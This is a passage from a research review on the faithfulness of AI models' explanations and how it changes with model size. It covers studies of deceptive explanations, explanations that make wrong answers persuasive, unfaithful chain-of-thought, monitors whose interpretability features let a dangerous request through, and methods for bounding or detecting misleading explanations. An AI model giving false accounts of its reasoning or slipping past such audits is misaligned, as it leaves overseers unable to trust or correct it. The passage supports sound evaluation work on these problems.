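| Spotting an illogical statement | 28, 78, 81 | 98, 91, 76 | 44, 40, 51 |

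From the smallest model to the largest, CC-SHAP falls on all three tasks and the other two measures rise on all three, so the direction of the trend depends on which column is used. I would not rely on any single column, because the scores come from 100 questions per task and several don't change steadily with model size.

Yeo and colleagues argue that SHAP is unreliable here because it tests the model on combinations of words that the model has probably never seen. When they changed a few words to make illogical statements logical, SHAP gave those words more weight than the rest in only 12 per cent of the logical statements, whereas their own method did so in nearly 95 per cent. The test with inserted words is flawed because it counts every case where the model's answer does not change as faithful. For the chat models, this was 10 to 70 per cent of cases. A model whose answers rarely change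 therefore scores well however poor its explanations are.

Neither CC-SHAP nor causal faithfulness checks what the explanation claims. An explanation stating that gender had no influence would score well if it depended on the words about gender as strongly as the answer does. Christiano and colleagues' reporter that uses the model's internal state as a random seed has the same flaw. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes Parcalabescu and Frank's results on model size as mixed.

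### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that calling this text "faithful" can mean either that it correctly describes the model's reasons or that the answer depends on it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. On most of the tasks they tried, the reasoning became less faithful as models became larger and more capable.

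This is compatible with the positive trend that Siegel and colleagues found. A capable model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything down, so altering the written steps doesn't change its answer. Those steps could still correctly describe how it reached the answer. An answer can also depend on every written step when the steps omit the main reason for it. The 2023 result also predates models trained specifically to reason at length.

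A longer chain of thought isn't necessarily more informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that in the Qwen 3 family, the explanations written for users had a higher gain than the raw chains of thought, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. More reasoning before answering made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more predictive but had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's.

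OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This matters to anyone who relies on written reasoning for oversight, but it can't establish a size trend, because successive flagship models also differ in many other ways.

### Highlighted words and image units

Older work on size concerns explanations that the model doesn't write itself. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used LIME to find the most important words for four versions of the language model DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They then removed these words and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The average fall was larger for the largest model than for the smallest on all three datasets (for example, 0.391 against 0.304 on commonsense questions). Agreement between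 the words LIME picked and the words people had highlighted hardly changed (0.230 against 0.233 on the same questions).

Heyen and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations are to some extent misaligned with the models' internal processes. This doesn't follow from the agreement scores, because a model can reach the right answer from words that people would not highlight. The rise in faithfulness scores is also hard to interpret. A more confident model starts from a higher probability, which can drop by more, so the score could rise even if LIME's choice of words were no better.

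*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models, using more than 120,000 responses about 767 units. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets made units easier to understand, and none of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. This goes against the hope that larger models have cleaner internal concepts, at least for single units in vision models. But if a unit is hard to understand, people are not necessarily easily misled about it.

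| Source | What it measures | Models | Direction as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Readers' predictions with and without the explanation | 18 models in five families | Up in Qwen 3, partly up in Gemma 3, no clear trend in proprietary models |
| Siegel and colleagues | Whether explanations mention inserted words that change the answer | 75 models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Up |
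| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether a model's own edit changes its answer | Ten models, 1 to over 70 billion parameters | Up |
| Matton and colleagues | Match between concepts that matter and concepts mentioned | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down |
| *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* | Whether the same words influence answer and explanation | Several language models | Mixed |
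| Yeo and colleagues | Three measures on the same questions | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Two up, one down |
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning | Language models of several sizes | Down on most tasks |
| Heyen and colleagues | Effect of removing the words LIME ranks highest | Four DeBERTaV3 models | Up, with flat agreement with people |
| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | How well people understand single units | Nine vision models | No improvement |

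### Ordinary explanations and the worst accepted one

All the self-explanation studies in the table evaluate the explanations a model happens to give and report an average or a rate, whereas $G$ is a worst case. Average faithfulness can rise with model size while $G$ stays the same or grows, because improving the typical explanation doesn't remove the bad ones that someone else could offer for the same answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that its measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case.

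Most of these tests also don't check whether a careful reader would believe the explanation. A small model's misleading explanation may be too clumsy to be believed, in which case it doesn't count towards $G$. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated larger models' explanations as more plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that readers accept a third of the highly misleading explanations from Qwen 3 0.6B and all of those from Qwen 3 32B. They would then accept a highly misleading explanation in 5.0 per cent of cases for the small model and 7.4 per cent for the large one, although the large model produces only half as many.

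Even ordinary explanations can state things that are very far from the truth. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then asked the models why they had chosen it. In three of the four models he tested, the explanation named the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and in the fourth in 6.4 per cent. His experiments did not settle whether the models used the expert's opinion internally when they wrote their explanations.

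*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes closest to testing which other explanations a reader might accept, because it swaps explanations between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly her short time at the company, while Sonnet's was her low salary and junior position, given her age and degree. When the researchers changed her record to show a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

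Both explanations fit the first answer, so a reader who saw only that answer would have had no reason to reject either. But on the related question, the wrong explanation led to the largest possible error. Swapping explanations reduced the gain by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, but nobody had selected these explanations to mislead. Wider toy networks had more valid circuits in exhaustive counts, but no study in the table searched for the most misleading explanation that a reader would still accept.

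## Whether readers can tell true explanations from misleading ones

People who read an explanation of an AI model's output can come to believe either a false answer or a false account of how the model reached its answer. A patient who accepts a wrong diagnosis because a chatbot argued well for it believes a false answer. A loan applicant who knows that the bank refused her, but thinks the reason was her low income when the model looked only at her postcode, believes a false account.

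The gap $G$ concerns false accounts of what a model relied on, but most experiments with readers have studied false answers. Their results may not carry over to $G$, because readers have to check an account differently from an answer. A patient can compare a model's diagnosis with other medical facts, but she can't use those facts to find out what the model relied on.

### Law students and a bail model

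Lakkaraju and Bastani measured how a misleading explanation affects people's decisions. They first asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should use. The students most often chose earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most often rejected race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

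| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation tailored to the students | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

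Each group had only about ten students. But if 9.1 and 88 per cent stand for 1 student out of 11 and 8 out of 9, chance would produce such a difference less than once in 1,000 times. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of the reasons they gave for their answers were about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

If distance means the change in the share of readers who would deploy the model, the tailored explanation is 0.79 from the true one. Because the groups were small, this is only a rough lower bound on $G$ for this model, these readers and a test that requires 98 per cent fidelity. False content misled the students only when it changed something they cared about. The explanation with all four features was also partly false, since the model ignores jail terms and missed court dates, but students who read it reached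 nearly the same verdict as those who saw the real rules.

The students had no individual decisions to compare with the rules, so even a very careful reader could not have detected the deception. The experiment therefore measures how much damage an undetectable false explanation does, not whether people could pick the true explanation if they saw both.

### Reversed labels and false headlines

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested whether people notice when a model's decision has been reversed. The model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and an attribution method highlighted the words that supported the label. Participants saw either the model's own label or the opposite one, with highlights that supported whichever label they saw. For example, a hostile review might be labelled "positive", with its few kind words highlighted.

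The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. Each participant rated 25 labels on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that the label was correct. The average was 3.74 for the model's own labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. This difference is statistically significant but very small for a task that most adults can do by reading the review. The model is wrong about 13 per cent of reviews, so some reversed labels were right. If the reviews were typical, correcting for this would raise the difference only to about 0.22.

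We can't tell how much the highlights contributed, because nobody rated labels without them. Inattentive participants who agreed with most labels would have produced similar numbers.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only this label, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About half of the labels were wrong.

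A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief (coefficient −1.72) and an explanation lowered it further (−0.72). These coefficients may be interaction terms, in which case they have to be added to the figures for false headlines, giving net effects of about −1.0 and −0.4.

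Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the right answer have more room to move away from it than towards it. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can go up by one point or down by three. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance either, so the comparison with bare verdicts is safer to rely on.

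An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also used trivia. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes an explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The published results cover only headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them, but it shows that researchers can also mislabel a true explanation as false.

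### Arguments for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, use the term adversarial helpfulness for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and chose a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the correct one. They then instructed language models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. One question was about what a government sometimes has too much of, and the options included "control" and "trouble", which counts as wrong. GPT-3.5's explanation for "trouble" was that governments face many conflicts and challenges, which hold up decisions.

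Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. Three other language models gave the same ratings.

| Reader | Who wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Crowd workers | Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Each of the three | 2.61 | 2.59 |
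| Vicuna-33B | Each of the three | 1.64 | 3.01 |
| WizardLM-70B | Each of the three | 3.35 | 3.70 |

All three increases among the crowd workers are statistically significant. GPT-4's explanations seem by far the most persuasive, but the wrong answers they accompanied still ended up with the lowest rating. The groups of crowd workers already differed by up to 0.78 points in their ratings before reading any explanation, so they were probably not comparable. The experiment therefore can't show whether more capable models mislead people more.

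People's knowledge limited which false claims the explanations could defend. In a second task, the explanation had to defend a false claim about how two sentences are related. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible, for people or models, to write a sufficiently logical argument that one sentence contradicts another when it actually follows from it, so they asked only for arguments that the two sentences were neutral, meaning that one neither follows from nor contradicts the other. For example, one sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a path into water, and the other said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 defended "neutral" by pointing out that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path, as if the question were whether it was a complete summary. GPT-4 Turbo classified more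 than 90 per cent of the explanations in this task as reframing the question in some way.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible they found answers to commonsense questions. An answer's average rating rose when people saw a language model's argument for it and fell when they saw one against it. People's views shifted even though ordinary adults count as experts on common sense. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites this work and a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues as evidence that people often find models' explanations persuasive when the answer is wrong, and warns that they may then overlook errors.

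All these experiments measure whether readers believe a model's answers. The models in Ajwani and colleagues' study had not chosen the answers they defended, so their explanations could not be true or false accounts of that choice. A reader who resists such arguments might still believe a false account of why a model gave a correct answer.

### Models as readers

Vicuna and WizardLM also rated the wrong answers as more convincing after reading the explanations, while Mixtral's ratings hardly changed. But each model's average rating afterwards was the same to two decimal places whether GPT-4, Claude or GPT-3.5 had written the explanation. If the models had responded to the content of the explanations, their averages should have differed at least slightly. Either the presence of an explanation mattered more than its content, or the published table contains a mistake. Ajwani and colleagues advise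 caution because Mixtral gave every item the same rating on one task.

Palta and colleagues found that language models, in a larger set of 13,600 ratings, were influenced in similar ways to people. Such models would be of little help to readers trying to tell true explanations from misleading ones.

Researchers could instead train a model to be a better reader. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) learns to write convincing solutions to mathematical problems, including wrong ones, and another (the verifier) learns to catch the wrong ones. Researchers can change the size of each model separately, so they can use the game to test whether a larger verifier keeps up with a larger prover. But a verifier that catches wrong solutions may still be unable to recognise a false explanation of how a model works.

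Schneider and colleagues tested whether machines could detect misleading explanations. They altered the highlights in the film reviews, either by leaving out certain words or by randomly distorting every word's relevance score. Detectors trained on examples of honest and altered explanations were rarely right more than 60 per cent of the time when the alterations were slight, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent when the alterations were stronger.

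A second method needs no examples of deception. The auditor trains 35 stand-in models to reproduce the decisions that the provider has reported. She then calculates explanations for the stand-ins and checks whether the provider's explanation is further from their average than one would expect. Let $a_i$ be the true relevance score of word $i$ and $m_i$ the stand-ins' average score. If the provider multiplies $a_i$ by $1+U$, where $U$ is a random number between $-k$ and $k$, the expected squared distance from the average is

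$$\mathbb{E}\big[((1+U)a_i-m_i)^2\big]=(a_i-m_i)^2+\frac{a_i^2k^2}{3}$$

The term $(a_i-m_i)^2$ is present even when the explanation is honest, because the stand-ins are not exact copies of the model. A deceptive explanation adds only $a_i^2k^2/3$, so it goes undetected if this amount is small compared with the first term. The method caught every deceptive model when $k$ was 0.8, meaning scores were off by up to 80 per cent, but it missed some when the distortion was smaller.

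Detection was harder when the stand-ins differed in their design as well as their training data. A false explanation is harder to spot when the honest explanations of similar models already disagree. If explanations of large models vary more from one training run to the next, providers of those models could lie more without being caught. Schneider and colleagues didn't vary the size of the model, so this is still a conjecture.

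### What helps a reader

Readers sometimes need to know the subject to spot a false answer. Schneider and colleagues prove that no detector can identify certain consistent lies from decisions and explanations alone. For example, if a provider always swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and supplies matching explanations, only someone who knows what cats and dogs are will notice.

In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, but the experiment didn't measure what they actually knew. *From Plausible to Actionable* expects doctors to notice flawed reasoning that impresses lay readers. This is reasonable for diagnoses, but knowing medicine doesn't tell a doctor what information a model used. Expertise can even make a misleading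 explanation more convincing. The misleading bail explanation worked so well because it contained the facts that the law students thought a good model should use.

Readers can also check whether an argument supports its conclusion. When a deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it did, a difference about as large as the increase explanations had produced. For true headlines, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant. Danry and colleagues infer that logic matters only for false headlines, but the two differences are too similar to support this. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead.

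Checking the logic of a misleading set of rules does little to expose it. The rules for the bail model are internally consistent and match 98 per cent of its decisions. Readers need information about the model itself, which Lakkaraju and Bastani tried to provide with an interactive tool that let users ask, for example, how the predictions depended on race and gender. Only one of the six law students who used the tool said they would trust the model, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the tailored explanation. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate. The tool also gave accurate answers, and a provider who wanted to hide the role of race would have no reason to offer such a tool.

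Looking for counterexamples requires less cooperation, because the auditor doesn't need to see inside the model. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two cases differ in only one feature and receive different decisions, any explanation that gives that feature no influence must be false. At the bank, such a pair would be two applicants who differ only in their postcodes, only one of whom gets a loan. There may be no such pair among the applicants, but the more decisions the auditor can collect, the better her chances of finding one.

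An opposing explanation might help too, because Palta and colleagues found that arguments against an answer make it less plausible to readers. But arguments against a correct answer could have the same effect. Hearing both sides only helps if readers then tend to believe the true one, and we can't tell whether they do from changes in average ratings for one-sided arguments. If the arguments are long, as in the physics debates, even an honest opponent may be unable to find the flaw. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that language models present doctors with evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let the doctors decide, but doesn't test this.

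An opponent could best challenge a false explanation of a model by offering a rival explanation and a case where the two predict different decisions. For example, if the false explanation is that a bank's model decides by income, a reader who sees that the bank turned down a well-paid applicant could reject it without having to judge which side argued better.

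## How the distance could be bounded and measured across model sizes

Researchers can rarely calculate the gap $G$ directly, but they can narrow it down from two sides. A search for misleading explanations gives a lower bound $L$, and a proof or an exhaustive check gives an upper bound $U$, so that

$$L \le G \le U$$

If the large model's $L$ is above the small model's $U$, the gap is certainly larger for the large model. If the two intervals overlap, the gap may be larger, smaller or the same.

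### An attack from below and a proof from above

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate such an interval for a related quantity. Researchers substitute readable parts, such as transcoders and sparse autoencoders, for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's signals as a short list of active features. Ladner and Althoff measure how far the substitute's output can be from the real signals when synonyms replace words in the input. An attack that searches for inputs with a large difference gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, a program called a verifier computes a set containing every output that the model's part and its substitute could produce for a whole region of inputs, and proves that the difference stays below a limit.

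For GPT-2, both bounds rise in the later layers. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the substitutes are less faithful there, since a weak verifier could explain a rise in the upper bound but not in the lower bound. This inference is reasonable, but it would be conclusive only if a late layer's lower bound exceeded an early layer's upper bound.

Their maximum covers all inputs in a region for one fixed explanation, whereas $G$ covers all accepted explanations. Their verifier also handles only one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so the region for each layer is built from the signals that altered sentences produced there.

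The attacks alone show how easily the explanation can change. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the 20 most active features in GPT-2's worst-affected layer had an overlap of only 0.27 with the original 20. In one of their examples, features about workplace culture replaced features about growing a pathogen, so an auditor who read only the features would have let a dangerous request through. But 21 per cent of these edits also changed the model's prediction of the next word, so some of the new features may accurately describe a model that is itself sensitive to small edits.

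### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

An upper bound on $G$ is easier to get if the acceptance test rejects most false explanations. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, propose a strict test for accounts of a network's internal mechanism. It has three steps:

1. The researcher states a hypothesis as a diagram of a calculation and matches each step to a component of the network. Suppose the network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A registers whether the first number is above 3, B registers whether the second is above 3, a later component combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant.
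2. The algorithm swaps activations that are interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. While the network runs on (5, 6, 7), it may give A the activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It may not do this for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. C can take its activation from any input. Working back from the output, the algorithm makes as many permitted swaps as possible.
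3. The researcher measures how much of the network's performance survives.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is a measure of how bad the network's predictions are:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{model}}}\times 100$$

Here $\ell_{\text{model}}$ is the intact network's loss, $\ell_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $\ell_{\text{random}}$ is its loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. If the hypothesis is true, the swaps should not change the loss, and the score should be 100.

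Chan and colleagues applied the test to a two-layer language model. The model can complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. It does this with induction heads, components that find the previous occurrence of a word fragment and copy what followed it. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each fragment with the one before it, and the induction heads look for a fragment marked with the current one. The table gives the share of the induction heads' contribution that remained after the swaps under each successive hypothesis.

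| Hypothesis | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account, in which the rest of the first layer has no influence on the induction heads | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also matter, but only through their average attention pattern | 62% |
| The induction heads also use the last three fragments when they search | 76% |
| In addition, several first-layer heads matter in ways that the hypothesis leaves open | 91% |
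| As in the third row, but the heads that look for copies of a fragment act as if they saw only the current one | 86% |

The standard account scored badly, although it would have sounded convincing to most readers. The fourth hypothesis scored best, partly because it is vaguer about what some heads do, so the algorithm could make fewer swaps. Chan and colleagues were dissatisfied with this vagueness and went on to the fifth. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific, and the same problem would affect comparisons across model sizes.

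### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can still get a perfect score on the test. In an example by Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the score of the correct next word, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. If a researcher claims that only the induction head contributes, the test replaces the other activations with ones from unrelated text, which removes both of the other contributions. The total is still 10, so the test doesn't reveal the two omitted mechanisms. But on an input where the inhibitory head is active and the other components are not, the true total would be 7, and someone who relied on the hypothesis would expect 10.

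Chan and colleagues don't expect such exact cancellation to happen often by accident, but they note that it could if a researcher keeps adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the numbers match. Someone who wants to mislead could do the same deliberately.

A hypothesis can also make the network look better than it is. Suppose a model is asked for one digit, 0 or 1, of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model's best strategy is to guess on easy questions and answer "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average if half the questions are hard.

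A researcher now claims that the model knows the answers to the hard questions. If the answer to a hard question is 1, the algorithm may replace that question with any question to which the hypothesis assigns the answer 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the model guessed 1. The altered model therefore gets half of the hard questions right and never gets one wrong. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, although the hypothesis is completely false. The extra points could hide a serious omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

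### An opponent who restricts the swaps

Chan and colleagues suggest letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. The algorithm then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the additions allow, so the opponent in effect chooses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. If the result changes considerably, the original hypothesis was incomplete.

This would expose both false hypotheses. In the first example, the opponent adds the inhibitory head, so the −3 stays but the +3 disappears, and the total falls from 10 to 7. In the second, the opponent requires that hard questions replace only hard questions. The model then answers "I don't know" to all of them, and its average on hard questions falls from 5 to 0.

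Even a perfect opponent would fail to refute some false hypotheses. The swaps depend on which inputs a hypothesis groups together, not on how it describes them. If grouping the bank's data by postcode gives the same groups as grouping it by income, then "this component registers postcode" and "this component registers income" permit identical swaps. A very vague hypothesis, such as "the network computes the right answer", also gives an opponent little to refute. Chan and colleagues say they don't know how to reward specific hypotheses.

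Chan and colleagues consider a different problem more serious. Researchers often have to rewrite a network as an equivalent calculation before they can state a hypothesis about it, for instance by splitting one component into a sum of two. The opponent may need to split it differently, and there is no known way to combine two incompatible rewritings. The Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it. Chan and colleagues also guess that no efficient test could reject every false explanation. And since the opponent has to find the damaging addition, a hypothesis may survive only because the opponent was too weak to find one.

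### Short proofs from a known mechanism

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure of understanding. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would harm the model's accuracy most. The effects of omissions therefore can't cancel out and make the explanation look better than it is, as they can in causal scrubbing, and the proof guarantees a minimum accuracy.

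They trained a one-layer transformer 151 times, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The resulting networks all use the same mechanism. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies the number it attends to most. The table shows how much knowing this mechanism helps in a proof. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations, as a measure of the proof's length.

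| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Divide the network into three paths and check only simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the way attention increases with the size of the number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate two of the paths, using only a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

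The second proof needs about four million times less computing than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. It relies on a theorem that if a network of this type is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more varied sequences related to them. The last proof is vacuous, meaning it guarantees almost nothing, even though the networks are nearly perfect.

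Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful explanation tended to give a better guarantee. One group of proofs treats the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. The more closely a network fitted this description, the higher its guaranteed accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick, the guarantee in the third row falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, although the explanation and the proof's length stay the same. A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is false.

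### Why the errors accumulate

In the last proof, each approximation is harmless by itself, but the network multiplies several matrices together, and the proof has to allow for the worst way their errors could combine. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a real network don't build up.

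*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the problem spreads through the layers. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the limit on the error after layer $l$, let $K_l$ be the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and let $\eta_l$ be the new error that the explanation introduces there. Then the limit is

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\eta_l$$

Suppose each layer added an error of 0.01 and could at most double the error it received from the layer before. The limit on the total error would be about 41 after 12 layers and about 168,000 after 24. If the layers didn't magnify errors at all, the limits would be 0.12 and 0.24. The real error might be tiny in every case.

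The formula comes from an attempt to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which describes the signals in all layers with one shared set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the limits were informative within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once. Special training raised the strongest feature's average share of each neuron's input from 30 to 80 per cent, while the error in reconstructing the model's signals rose by only 20 per cent. This trade-off looked very similar in models whose sizes differed about a thousandfold, which is mildly encouraging for larger models.

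As with the curvature bound, a rising upper bound therefore doesn't show that the gap is growing. Bounds from such proofs would rise across a series of larger models even if $G$ were the same at every size.

### Circuits with guarantees

Verifiers can also strengthen the test for a circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. A verifier then proves that the two outputs differ by no more than a fixed tolerance throughout a region around each test image. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search for circuits but checked them only on sampled images.

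| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Therefore, most circuits that pass the usual test fail on some input very close to those the researchers tried.

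The proof still only concerns outputs, so more than one explanation can satisfy it. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts whose outputs it combines with XOR. The result always equals $x_2$. One part outputs $x_2$, so it forms a valid circuit alone. Two other parts output $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which also combine to give $x_2$. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither has an unnecessary part. But they share no parts, so they are as far apart in stated content as two circuits can be.

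*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same if someone makes a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This stability addresses the problem that two analysts with slightly different data may publish different circuits. But a false explanation can be stable too. Ladner and Althoff imagine a substitute that has the same harmless features for every input, and it would pass any test of stability.

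None of these methods yet gives a useful guarantee for a whole language model of practical size. Gross and colleagues use one-layer networks, and Hadad and colleagues use small image classifiers. Ladner and Althoff attack models as large as Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, but their proofs cover only single layers.

### A series of models with one planted behaviour

To find out how $G$ depends on model size, experimenters would have to keep everything else the same. In the bank example, they could train language models with, say, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters to approve or refuse loan applications, and plant the same rule about postcodes in each.

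The models should belong to one family, because a series that changed its type of attention halfway could show a trend unrelated to size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that the type of attention determined the shape of circuits more reliably than the number of parameters did. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, a design meant to save computing, and diffuse in models with ordinary multi-head attention.

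Each model size also needs several training runs. Even among Gross and colleagues' nearly identical networks, the guarantee of 70.2 per cent had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a small difference between one model of each size would be weak evidence that size caused it.

The experimenters must check at every size that the model really uses the planted rule, for example with the kind of swaps InterpBench used to enforce its mechanisms. A large model may learn the postcode rule and also learn to use income, in which case the planted rule would be only part of the true explanation.

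They then fix four things:

- **Language and length.** An explanation is a list of up to ten rules built from 50 conditions, such as "income below 20,000".
- **Pass mark.** A list must agree with the model on at least 90 per cent of 10,000 ordinary applications. (An ablation score would be a poor choice, since it can rank a worse circuit above a better one.)
- **Distance.** The experimenters compare how well the lists predict the model's decisions on 10,000 new applications, in which postcode and income no longer go together.
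- **Search effort.** The search for misleading lists can try the same number of candidates at every size.

In an invented example, the true explanation for one model size predicts 92 per cent of the new cases correctly. It misses the other 8 because the model learned the rule imperfectly. The worst accepted list that the search finds predicts 61 per cent correctly, so the gap is at least 31 percentage points.

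This gives $L = 31$. Without further work, $U$ is 92, because a list could at worst predict none of the cases. The experimenters can close this interval by allowing only three rules per list, which leaves about 1.9 million possible lists. They run each model once on the applications, store its decisions and compare every list with them. This gives the exact gap for this language, this test and these applications, and the comparison takes no longer for a model with 10 billion parameters than for one with 100 million. With ten rules there are nearly $10^{20}$ lists, too many to check, and free-text explanations can't be enumerated at all.

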